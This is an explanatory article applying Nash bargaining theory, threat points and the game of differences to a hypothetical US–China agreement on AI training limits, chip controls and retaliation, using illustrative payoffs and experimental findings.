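# Nash bargaining and threat points in an international AI agreement: how a side's bargaining position depends on its capacity to retaliate

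## What would states bargain over, and what is a threat point?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies people, firms or states who would all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed its best-known result, a formula for the terms two rational bargainers would settle on. The formula's two inputs are the outcomes the sides could reach together and the outcome they are left with if the talks fail. Game theorists call the second input the disagreement point, or the threat point when the sides can make failure worse for each other.

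Economists use bargaining theory to study wage talks, and political scientists use it to study war and trade. It applies to artificial intelligence because the United States and China, the two leading states in the field, have begun to talk about AI, and each can hurt the other.

### The two states and the distance between them

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that any serious agreement has to start with the United States and China, because most work on the most capable systems happens there. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Other states therefore matter mostly because they could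 join later or undermine the deal, so a theory of two bargainers is a reasonable place to begin.

How far China is behind depends largely on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and counts the days since a public US model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, and it grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out.

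That figure rests on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's Intelligence Index is less favorable to Chinese models. In October the firm revised that index, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more private questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese column on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the new version, against 65 for the leading US model, Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one.

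Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also point to a longer lag. In April CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was roughly level with a US model from the previous December. Barry calculated for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the best open-weight model, also from Z.ai, trails by six to seven months in hacking ability.

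The evidence doesn't support an estimate of the lag much more precise than three to eight months. The low end may be too low, because public tests may favour Chinese models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, but CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself. Raschka's count also leaves out models that the laboratories have built but not released. The lag between current models is also a poor measure of the capacity to build the next ones. McGuire estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms this year. McGuire, who ran US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, wants Washington to widen the lead before it bargains.

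### What an agreement could contain

The most demanding measure states could bargain over is a limit on AI training. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic operations that the chips carry out. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have states ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek used about four times as much computation to train R1, the model that became well known in early 2025. Because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, their draft agreement also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

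Neither state would take the other's word that it was keeping to agreed limits, so the limits would require inspection. Inspectors could count chips, because training at the frontier takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones that few firms can make. Scher and colleagues propose that states locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check what they are doing, with interviews and whistleblower protection to help detect research that chips do not reveal. But inspection can expose commercial and military secrets. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this risk is too great for ordinary arms control, since military and civilian AI are often the same thing. They suggest a smaller bargain in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would set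 common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military systems recognisable.

States can also bargain over what one side gives the other, most obviously access to chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China if the US government took 25 percent of each sale (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). A government can make such a concession almost any size by varying the chip model, the quantity and the fee. States could share the benefits of AI more directly as well. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reward for joining, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps volume, lists technology-sharing among the inducements that might make a rival content to leave the status quo alone.

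Some measures require little of either side, such as a channel for talking when something goes wrong. The US and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents after a summit in Washington in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Another was their 2024 agreement that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Measures that require more of them remain unsettled. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) still listed AI chips and export controls among the big disputes.

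### Why this is a bargain and more than a prisoner's dilemma

Writers on AI competition often use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state chooses to race or hold back. Racing is better for each state whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. The model captures the real temptation to cheat, but it has only one cooperative outcome, so the states have no terms of cooperation to bargain over.

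Babic and Wong prefer another game, the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Cooperation is stable once it starts, since no hunter gains by leaving for a rabbit while the others keep to the stag, but the hunters lack confidence in one another. The comparison seems fair for gains such as avoiding an accidental escalation. But it leaves out how the gains are divided, which has been much of the trouble in the talks held so far. McGuire recalls that at the AI dialogue of 2024 the American side sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while the Chinese side sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He takes this to mean that Beijing did not take safety seriously, though a simpler reading is that the two delegations had come to negotiate different deals.

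Many agreements could be better than none, but the two states rank them differently. For example, a cap on training might lower the risk of a disaster that neither state wants, whether American chip controls stay in place or are lifted. Washington would prefer to keep the controls and Beijing would prefer to have them lifted, so each has reason to hold out. The cap itself also looks like a concession by both states. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their proposal, while McGuire expects China to resist any limit that stops it from catching up.

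### Payoffs, the feasible set and the threat point

A *payoff*, or utility, is a number that represents how much a side values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, such as wealth, security, prestige and the chance of an accident. Payoffs must show how strongly a side prefers one outcome to another, as well as which one it prefers. For example, if a state is indifferent between getting one outcome for sure and a fair coin toss between two others worth 10 and 70, the sure outcome is worth 40 to it.

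This example has two states, a leader L that is ahead in AI and a follower F that is behind. An agreement between them can produce up to 100 units of value, which they may divide in any way. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured what an AI agreement would be worth to the United States or China, and no formula converts a lag in months into units of payoff.

The *feasible set* is the collection of all pairs of payoffs that some agreement could bring about. Writing *u*<sub>L</sub> and *u*<sub>F</sub> for the two payoffs, it consists here of every pair of numbers, neither below zero, with

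*u*<sub>L</sub> + *u*<sub>F</sub> ≤ 100.

On a graph, the possible agreements form a triangle. Agreements on its sloping edge use all 100 units, while those inside it waste some. If clumsy inspections waste 15 units, for example, only 85 remain to divide. The straight edge reflects an assumption of *transferable value*, meaning that the sides can shift value between them one for one through money, chips or market access. The H200 fee shows that they can do something similar in practice, though a unit of national security may not trade for a unit of market access at any fixed rate.

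If the talks fail, L gets 30 and F gets 10. L gets more because it expects to do better out of a continued race. These are the *no-deal payoffs*, and the pair (30, 10) is the *threat point*: what the two sides get if they reach no agreement and carry out whatever they threatened. So far neither has threatened anything, and the pair describes only the race going on as before. The *surplus* is what an agreement adds in total:

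100 − (30 + 10) = 60.

Neither state will sign for less than its no-deal payoff, so if they waste nothing, L must get between 30 and 90 and F between 10 and 70. Within those ranges, one state can gain only if the other gets less.

| Outcome | L's payoff | F's payoff | L's gain over no deal | F's gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap on training, chip controls stay | 70 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
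| Cap on training, chip controls lifted | 45 | 55 | 15 | 45 |

A surplus need not exist. McGuire holds that no effective safety agreement is attainable while China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking its word. The example can show the effect of China's belief that it can catch up. If F rated its chances in the race so highly that it valued having no deal at 75, the no-deal payoffs would add up to 105, more than any agreement could provide. McGuire proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, which would lower F's no-deal payoff. His evidence that China's payoff is so high is thin, resting mainly on one meeting and on Beijing's record in arms control. The mechanism is still sound. Each government's bargaining position depends on what it expects to happen without a deal, so two governments that are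 both too optimistic about a race can fail to reach an agreement that would have benefited both.

### What happens when F can hurt L

McGuire writes for the leader, but the follower can also try to move the threat point. Suppose F acquires some means of retaliation, such as control over a material that L's industry needs. If talks failed, F could use it to reduce L's payoff by 20 units and its own by 5. If F would really do so, the threat point moves from (30, 10) to (10, 5). The feasible set stays the same, since F does not retaliate if the two agree. The surplus rises to 85 because failure has become worse for both. L would now accept as little as 10 instead of 30, and F's minimum has dropped from 10 to 5. The range of possible agreements has therefore widened in both directions, but the range alone does not show where in it the two will settle.

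All of this depends on what F would actually do, and people often confuse three kinds of statement about that. In a threat, the speaker says it will harm the other side unless that side complies, even though doing so would leave the speaker worse off, as when F says it will cut off the material. In a warning, the speaker describes harm that would follow a refusal anyway, either from events or because the speaker would then have its own reasons to act, as when L says that an unregulated race will probably end in an accident. In a promise, the speaker commits to reward compliance with something it would otherwise keep, such as a supply of chips.

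If F becomes able to hurt L, should F's terms improve, by how much, and under what conditions? Bargaining theorists have used "should" both to predict what two clear-headed governments would sign and to judge what an impartial arbiter ought to recommend. An arbiter may have good reason not to reward a state for the damage it can do.

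## How does the Nash solution turn a threat point into terms?

In the running example, both states prefer any division that gives L between 30 and 90 of the 100 units to having no deal. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash proposed a rule for picking one division from such a range. He meant it to cover many kinds of bargaining, including "state trading between two nations". He assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The last assumption excludes retaliation, so the 1950 theory takes the threat point as given. Nash added retaliation in 1953.

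### Four axioms and one formula

Nash listed properties, or axioms, that a reasonable outcome should have, and proved that only one rule satisfies all of them. He did not try to describe the offers and counter-offers.

*Efficiency* means that the sides do not settle for one agreement when another would make both better off. *Symmetry* means that two sides in identical positions get equal payoffs. *Independence of units* means that changing the scale on which a side's payoffs are measured does not change the outcome. Doubling all of F's payoffs, or adding five to each, does not change F's preferences, so F should end up with the same chips and the same inspections. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that if some agreements become unavailable, the sides should still choose the agreement they would have chosen before, as long as it is still available and the threat point has not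 changed.

The rule that satisfies all four is to choose the feasible agreement that maximises

(*u*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>L</sub>)(*u*<sub>F</sub> − *d*<sub>F</sub>),

where *d*<sub>L</sub> and *d*<sub>F</sub> are the no-deal payoffs and neither side accepts less than its own. Each bracket is one side's gain over no deal, so the Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains.

The proof begins by rescaling the payoffs, as independence of units allows, so that the threat point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, the sides could agree on a lottery that gave them (1, 1) most of the time and that other agreement occasionally, and the lottery would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line where the payoffs add up to 2. It fits inside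 a larger, symmetric set with this line as its upper edge. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for the larger set. That point is also in the original set, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it must be the solution there too.

### The terms for L and F

If L and F waste nothing, their gains add up to the surplus of 60. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each state gains 30, and the product is 900. Adding these gains to the threat-point payoffs gives L 30 + 30 = 60 and F 10 + 30 = 40. These numbers are illustrative.

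The two agreements in the earlier table have smaller products. A cap on training with chip controls in place gives L a gain of 40 and F a gain of 20, a product of 800. The same cap with the controls lifted gives L 15 and F 45, a product of 675. The Nash solution lies between them. To reach it, L might keep the controls and transfer 10 units to F in some other form, or lift only some of the controls.

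Whenever value is transferable, each side gets its no-deal payoff plus half the surplus. For L this is

*u*<sub>L</sub> = *d*<sub>L</sub> + ½(100 − *d*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>F</sub>) = 50 + ½(*d*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>F</sub>),

and F gets 50 − ½(*d*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>F</sub>). L's 60 is half the total plus half of the 20 units by which its no-deal payoff exceeds F's.

The division depends only on the difference between the two no-deal payoffs. Suppose both governments came to think that an AI race was more dangerous, and both no-deal payoffs fell by 10, to 20 and 0. The surplus would grow from 60 to 80, but the terms would still be 60 and 40. A danger that both states share equally gives them more reason to sign without strengthening either side's position. A danger that falls on only one of them does change the terms. Each unit that L loses from its no-deal payoff lowers its payoff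 under the agreement by half a unit and raises F's by the same amount. McGuire's advice to widen the American lead before bargaining makes sense under this formula, provided that a wider lead would increase the difference between the no-deal payoffs.

### Risk aversion

An equal division of the surplus depends on the straight edge of the feasible set. The edge bends if one side is risk-averse about what it receives. Suppose L and F are sharing 100 units of some good, such as money, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. L values every unit equally. F's utility is the square root of its share, so that it would accept 25 units for certain in place of a coin toss between 100 and nothing. If L's share is *x*, the Nash solution maximises

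*x* · √(100 − *x*),

which is largest when *x* is about 67. F gets about 33, although its no-deal payoff is no worse than L's.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives an equivalent case in which a country negotiates with the European Union over the tariff it may keep while it joins. When the country becomes risk-averse, its tariff falls from one half to one third. Under the Nash solution, a side always does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The usual explanation is that a risk-averse side concedes more to avoid the chance of ending up with nothing. Nash's axioms don't include that chance, though some later models of alternating offers do.

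### Bargaining weights

Nash described his symmetry axiom as expressing "equality of bargaining skill". Economists who think that one side is the better bargainer often drop it and use the asymmetric Nash solution, which maximises

(*u*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>*w*</sup>(*u*<sub>F</sub> − *d*<sub>F</sub>)<sup>1−*w*</sup>.

Here *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is L's bargaining weight. With transferable value, L gets the fraction *w* of the surplus. A weight of one half again gives 60 and 40. A weight of two thirds gives 70 and 30, the agreement that leaves the chip controls in place. A weight of one quarter gives 45 and 55, the agreement that lifts them.

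So some weight will fit any deal the two states sign. An analyst who sees that the controls stay in place can report that L had a weight of two thirds, but this only restates that L got two thirds of the surplus. The weight may also hide a mistake about the threat point. If the true no-deal payoffs were 45 and 5, the ordinary Nash solution would give 70 and 30 even if the two sides bargained with equal skill.

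Weights yield a testable prediction if the analyst fixes them in advance. L's payoff rises by 1 − *w* for each unit added to its own no-deal payoff, and by *w* for each unit taken from F's. With a weight of two thirds, L gains twice as much from worsening F's alternative as from improving its own. An analyst could check the prediction against a long series of similar negotiations, but the United States and China have had no such series on AI.

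### Are the axioms reasonable?

Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that symmetry does not follow from rationality. He imagined two people who can have $100 once they agree how to divide it, and who readily settle on $80 and $20 because each expects that division and knows the other does too. He could find no mistake in their reasoning. In his view, bargainers need a shared expectation, which can come from mathematical symmetry, a precedent or a number on a blackboard. On this account, chip controls already in force might become the expected terms simply because both governments are used to them.

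*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) gives a reason to expect an equal split. In its model, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher wins a larger share but makes the talks more likely to collapse. The side with the larger share would lose more from a collapse, so it has less reason to be tough, and two otherwise identical sides end up with half each. But the model assumes that toughness works equally well for both sides, which is close to what Schelling doubted.

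Theorists have argued most about independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist William Thomson, who has edited a collection on bargaining theory, wrote that it had drawn "the sharpest criticisms", in a passage that the blog post *Independence and Implementation* (2011) quotes. The running example shows why. Suppose Congress makes it impossible to relax chip controls far enough to give F more than 40 units. The Nash solution still gives L 60 and F 40, because that agreement is still available. F now gets the most it could get, while L gets 60 when it could have hoped for 90. L's negotiators would surely object to making all the concessions.

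Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used different axioms to derive a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made. With F limited to 40, the largest possible gains are 60 for L and 30 for F, so L must gain twice as much as F. L gets 70 and F gets 30. In the earlier example with a risk-averse F, the rule gives L 62 units instead of 67.

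Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the disputed axiom with a requirement that if the feasible set expands in one side's favour and the other's best possible payoff stays the same, the first side should not lose. The Nash solution can violate this. For example, if the threat point is (0, 0) and the edge of the feasible set runs in straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0), the Nash solution gives each side 75. If better inspection technology then pushes the edge out to a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70), F can have at least as much as before, whatever L receives. But the Nash solution now gives L 100 and F 70, which is 5 less than F had before. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give each side about 77.

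Nash defended his axiom by imagining two people who agree on what would be fair if every option were open. He thought they should be willing to promise not to look outside some smaller set that contains that agreement. This argument is persuasive if the other options disappear by accident, but less so if L arranged for Congress to remove them. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, L gains from any law that limits what F can get, whereas under the Nash solution, L gains only if the law rules out the agreement they would otherwise have reached.

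The basic result of 60 and 40 still holds. When value is fully transferable, each state could gain at most 60, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also divides the surplus equally. The choice between the rules matters when the states can make some concessions only at a growing loss, or cannot make them at all.

### What people do in experiments

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) tested the axioms on 210 people, nearly all students, in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. They could chat and see what any division would earn each of them. Navarro and Veszteg varied the value of the hens and what each person would get without an agreement.

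The results supported efficiency, symmetry and even independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence of units failed because people cared about earning equal amounts of money, which a rule that ignores units cannot take into account. The most common agreement was an equal division. Some people accepted one when they would have earned more by refusing, although few did so when it meant giving up 62 percent or more of their no-deal payoff. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both predicted poorly. The best predictor, on average, was a rule called *deal-me-out*, which divides equally unless one side would do better without a deal, and then moves only as far from equality as that side needs. Under this rule L and F would get 50 each, and L's better no-deal payoff would not increase its share.

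Two other experiments suggest that no-deal payoffs affect bargaining outcomes, but less than theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) found that people responded to changes in these payoffs only about half as much as predicted. In the version where people could exchange offers freely, the response was about 60 percent of the prediction. At that rate, L would get 56 instead of 60.

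*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports an experiment in which 176 people in Aberdeen earned their no-deal payoffs by turning letters into numbers, then bargained over £10. In most cases, the no-deal payoffs again affected the agreed split less than the theory predicts. The effect roughly matched the theory when people could exchange offers freely and one of them had a no-deal payoff of more than half the total. An equal split would then have cost that person money, so it was no longer the easy answer.

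The experiments give a reason to treat the 60–40 result as an upper estimate of what L's advantage is worth, at least while neither state's no-deal payoff is more than half the total. But students sharing a few pounds are a poor guide to governments with teams of advisers. An equal split is also much easier to recognise in money than in a deal that trades training limits for chip licences, so it may attract states less.

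### A prediction or a recommendation?

Such evidence counts against the Nash solution only if the solution is a prediction. Nash wrote about what each side "should expect to get", and also called the result a "fair bargain". Kıbrıs interprets Nash as describing what rational bargainers do, and contrasts this with treating the rule as an arbitrator's advice. Schelling noted that two other game theorists, Luce and Raiffa, had reformulated Nash's theory in terms of arbitration, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Arbitration scheme* still presents it that way.

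The two readings need different defences, especially of the threat point's role. The formula uses only payoffs, so F's 10 counts the same whether F has few good engineers or L has cut off its supply of chips. This seems right for a prediction, since a government deciding whether to sign compares the deal with what it would get otherwise, whatever the cause. That reason does not justify an arbitrator in ignoring the cause. Kıbrıs mentions critics who object to any theory that judges a bargain by its payoffs alone, and their objection is strongest when one side has deliberately lowered the other's payoff.

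### What rival states do not know about each other

To predict the terms of an agreement, the theory also needs Nash's assumption that each side has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Rival governments are far from having that knowledge. Public estimates of China's lag in AI range from about three to eight months, and neither government can be sure what the other expects to gain from a race.

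This gives each side a reason to mislead the other. If F convinced L that F's no-deal payoff was 30 instead of 10, the formula would give them 50 each, a gain of 10 units for F. A state can also hide its attitude to risk. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two sides declare their preferences and the Nash solution then sets the terms. Each side does best by claiming to be indifferent to risk, whether or not it is. In the square-root example, F would get 50 units this way instead of 33, so the penalty for being risk-averse may disappear between governments that hide their risk aversion well.

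Bluffing, like too much optimism about a race, can prevent an agreement. If the no-deal payoffs that L and F claim add up to more than 100, no agreement can satisfy both, even though the true ones leave a surplus. Nash's efficiency axiom rules out such failures by assumption, so the formula is a better guide to the terms of an agreement than to the chance of reaching one. A government could try to prove its claims by showing its rival what its laboratories can do, but that might give away part of its lead.

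## How much is the capacity to retaliate worth?

The terms of 60 and 40 rest on a threat point that neither state chose, since the race goes on if the talks fail. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to bargainers who each decide what they will do to the other if there is no agreement. He derived the theory twice, once from a model of the negotiation and once from axioms. He wrote an earlier version, Nash (1950), for the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force.

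### Nash's two stages

In the first stage, each side picks a *threat*, the course of action it will follow if there is no agreement. A threat need not be hostile, since a side can choose to carry on with the race as before. It can also be a lottery, such as an even chance of an embargo. The two threats together determine the threat point. In the second stage, the sides bargain from that point, and if they fail to agree, they must carry out their threats.

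Nash's model relies on an umpire who compels bargainers to carry out their threats as well as their contracts. In a passage that Eric van Damme quotes in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Nash explained that carrying out a threat is generally not something a bargainer "would want to do, just of itself". Governments have no such umpire, so the model gives the value of a government's threat only if its rival believes it.

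For the second stage Nash used a simple game in which each side names the payoff it demands. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for. If not, both carry out their threats. Any pair of demands that exactly uses up the 100 units is an equilibrium, because asking for more would wreck the deal and asking for less would gain nothing. To choose among these equilibria, Nash supposed that the sides are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Say that L demands a gain of *x* over its no-deal payoff and F a gain of *y*, and that the probability *p* of the demands being compatible falls as *x* + *y* rises. L chooses *x* to maximise *x* · *p*, and F chooses *y* to maximise *y* · *p*. At their best choices

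*p* + *x* · *p*′ = 0 and *p* + *y* · *p*′ = 0,

where *p*′ is the rate at which *p* changes as the total demand rises. It follows that *x* = *y*. As the uncertainty shrinks to nothing, these equal gains come to use up the whole surplus, which is the Nash solution.

Each side can therefore work out in the first stage what terms any pair of threats would lead to. All those terms lie on the efficient edge of the feasible set, where one state can gain only if the other gets less. So although L and F both want a deal, their interests in the choice of threats are exactly opposed, which makes the game *strictly competitive*. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs (recounted in Abreu and Pearce 2007, *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*). Neither side has to guess what the other will threaten,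 because its own best threat guarantees it at least its equilibrium terms.

Nash's derivation from axioms adds two assumptions to those of his 1950 theory. As worded in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023), the first is that restricting a side's threats cannot make the game more valuable to that side. The second is that, for each side, both sides can be restricted to a single threat each without improving that side's result. Van Damme treats the second as equivalent to assuming that each side has a best threat. The first is compatible with Schelling's work, in which bargainers often gain by giving up options. They gain because giving up options makes their commitments believable, and in Nash's model an umpire already makes every commitment binding.

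### The game of differences

When value is transferable, the whole contest over threats comes down to one number. The Nash terms then depend only on the difference between the no-deal payoffs, so L wants that difference to be as large as possible, and F wants it to be as small as possible. For each pair of threats, subtract F's no-deal payoff from L's and treat the result as a payment from F to L. This is the *game of differences*. Its minmax value, δ, is the largest difference that L can secure whatever F threatens. It is also the smallest difference to which F can hold L. If *s* is the largest total that the two sides can reach together, the final payoffs are

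*u*<sub>L</sub> = *s*/2 + δ/2 and *u*<sub>F</sub> = *s*/2 − δ/2.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit this version of Nash's result to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Kalai and Kalai found it independently and called the outcome the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate it with a game in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

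| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Player 1: bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Player 1 gets more than half the total in the Nash solution, although the game looks symmetric and an equal split of 1.5 each would seem natural. The largest total is 3, which the players can reach in one cell that favours player 1 and in another that favours player 2. By randomising, each can guarantee itself an average payoff of 0 and no more. But player 1 is always one unit ahead in the top row and one unit behind in the bottom row, whichever column player 2 chooses. It can therefore secure a difference of 1 by choosing the top row, and the Nash payoffs are (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for player 1 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for player 2.

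Both players can retaliate in this game, but player 1's threat is stronger. If player 1 chooses top, player 2 can retaliate by moving from left to right, which lowers each player's payoff by three units. If player 2 chooses right in the hope of getting the payoffs (1, 2), player 1 can retaliate by choosing top, which reduces player 1's payoff by two units and player 2's by four.

In an even simpler game from Kohlberg and Neyman, one player decides whether both get 1 or both get 0, and the other has no choice. The solution still gives each player 1, because carrying out the threat would hurt both equally. Best threats can also cancel out when both sides have them. In an example from *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021), the best threats would leave each side with −2. The difference between the two sides' payoffs is then zero, so they split the available total of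 4 equally.

### Harm minus self-harm

Suppose that carrying out a threat would cost the other side *h* and the threatener *c*, on top of whatever else happens when talks fail. The threat shifts the difference between the no-deal payoffs by *h* − *c* in the threatener's favour. Half of any such shift passes into the terms, so the threat improves the threatener's payoff under the agreement by

(*h* − *c*)/2.

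In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, L would lose 20 units and F would lose 5 if F embargoed the material that L's industry needs. The threat of this embargo is worth (20 − 5)/2 = 7.5 units to F, and it lowers L's payoff from 60 to 52.5. L can threaten its own embargo, perhaps on chipmaking equipment, which would make F lose 8 units and L lose 6. That threat is worth only (8 − 6)/2 = 1 unit to L, and it raises L's payoff to 53.5.

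| Threats | L's no-deal payoff | F's no-deal payoff | Difference | Terms (L, F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60, 40 |
| L's embargo only | 24 | 2 | 22 | 61, 39 |
| F's embargo only | 10 | 5 | 5 | 52.5, 47.5 |
| Both embargoes | 4 | −3 | 7 | 53.5, 46.5 |

F and L each gain by threatening an embargo whether or not the other does, so both make their threats, and δ is 7. F's payoff if both embargoes are carried out is −3, so it would rather sign an agreement that gave it nothing.

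If L lost 12 units from its own embargo instead of 6, F would still lose 8, but threatening the embargo would lower L's payoff from 52.5 to 50.5, so L should not make the threat. For the same reason, a bigger threat can be worth less than a smaller one. Suppose F could also cut off all its trade with L, and that L would lose 35 and F would lose 28. This would do far more damage than the embargo on one material, but threatening it would improve F's terms by only 3.5.

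Two sides with full information always agree in this model, so neither embargo takes place. The 5 that F would lose from its own embargo still weakens its position, because it makes a failure of the talks worse for F. If the embargo did F no harm, F would improve its terms by 10 instead of 7.5. L can reduce the value of F's threat by stockpiling the material, which lowers *h*, or by making F more dependent on the income from selling it, which raises *c*. Lowering *h* or raising *c* by one unit improves L's terms by half a unit.

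Real talks can fail, and if they do, L and F are left with 40 units between them without any threats but only 1 with both embargoes. If the talks fail with probability *q*, F expects 40(1 − *q*) + 10*q* without threats and 46.5(1 − *q*) − 3*q* with both. F is better off with the threats only if *q* is below one third, assuming the threats do not themselves make failure more likely. F's gain may also be smaller than the formula implies. Anbarci and Feltovich found in 2013 that people who could exchange offers freely responded to changes in their disagreement payoffs only 60 percent as much as the formula predicts. At that rate, F's embargo would improve its terms by 4.5 units instead of 7.5, though nobody in that experiment was making threats.

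The simple rule holds only if the effects of the two sides' threats add together, and they do not if one side can prepare for what the other will do. Suppose F can cut off either of two materials, and L can arrange emergency supplies of only one. The net harm, *h* − *c*, is 4 if L has prepared for the right material and 20 if it has not. If F were certain to cut off one of them, L would prepare for that one, and the threat would be worth only 2 units to F. F's best threat is to choose between the two materials at random, with even odds. The average net harm is then 12 whichever supply L arranges, so the threat is worth 6 units.

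Kohlberg and Neyman extend the solution to many players to study "spoilers", such as a municipal employee who makes building permits needlessly expensive. They calculate that when a large number of people can produce only with a regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25 percent of the output. If a regulator who refused approval for no valid reason would face an expected punishment equal to a fraction *c* of the lost output, the value of the position shrinks by a factor of (1 − *c*)<sup>2</sup>. A punishment of half the lost output therefore cuts it to about 6 percent of the output. The term 1 − *c* is squared because the punishment reduces both the number of groups against which the threat is worth making and the net gain from making it. Between two states the effect is milder, as each unit of harm that a threat would do to the state making it lowers the threat's value by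 half a unit.

### Do other models give the same terms?

Nash reduced a negotiation to two moves, but real governments keep dealing with each other while they negotiate. In Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model, two bargainers make demands in every period and also take actions that affect both payoffs. Either can accept the other's offer at any time, and the agreement then binds both permanently. Almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium of this game. Abreu and Pearce narrow the possibilities by adding a small chance that each bargainer is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. A rational bargainer can then secure almost exactly Nash's terms by imitating a type that demands the share Nash's theory gives it, accepts nothing less, and carries out its Nash threat in every period until the other side gives in.

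Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, develop a suggestion about selecting equilibria that Nash made but did not pursue. The suggestion supports his solution in the two-stage game and extends to repeated games, where they find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem. In both papers the bargainers can sign enforceable contracts, which is a strong assumption for two rival states. *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* considers what happens if bargainers can choose whether to commit to their threats. The result is essentially Nash's with two bargainers but can differ with three.

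In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics think that whatever makes a side strong in a conflict should also help it in dividing the gains from avoiding one, so they reject an equal division of the surplus. In their example, two siblings inherit ten euros. If they went to court, seven euros would be wasted, the sibling with the better lawyer would get two, and the other would get one. Nash's formula splits the seven euros equally, which gives them 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics reason that the siblings will first secure two euros and one euro, then face a similar dispute over the remaining seven, and so on, until they have divided the ten euros two to one, or about 6.67 and 3.33.

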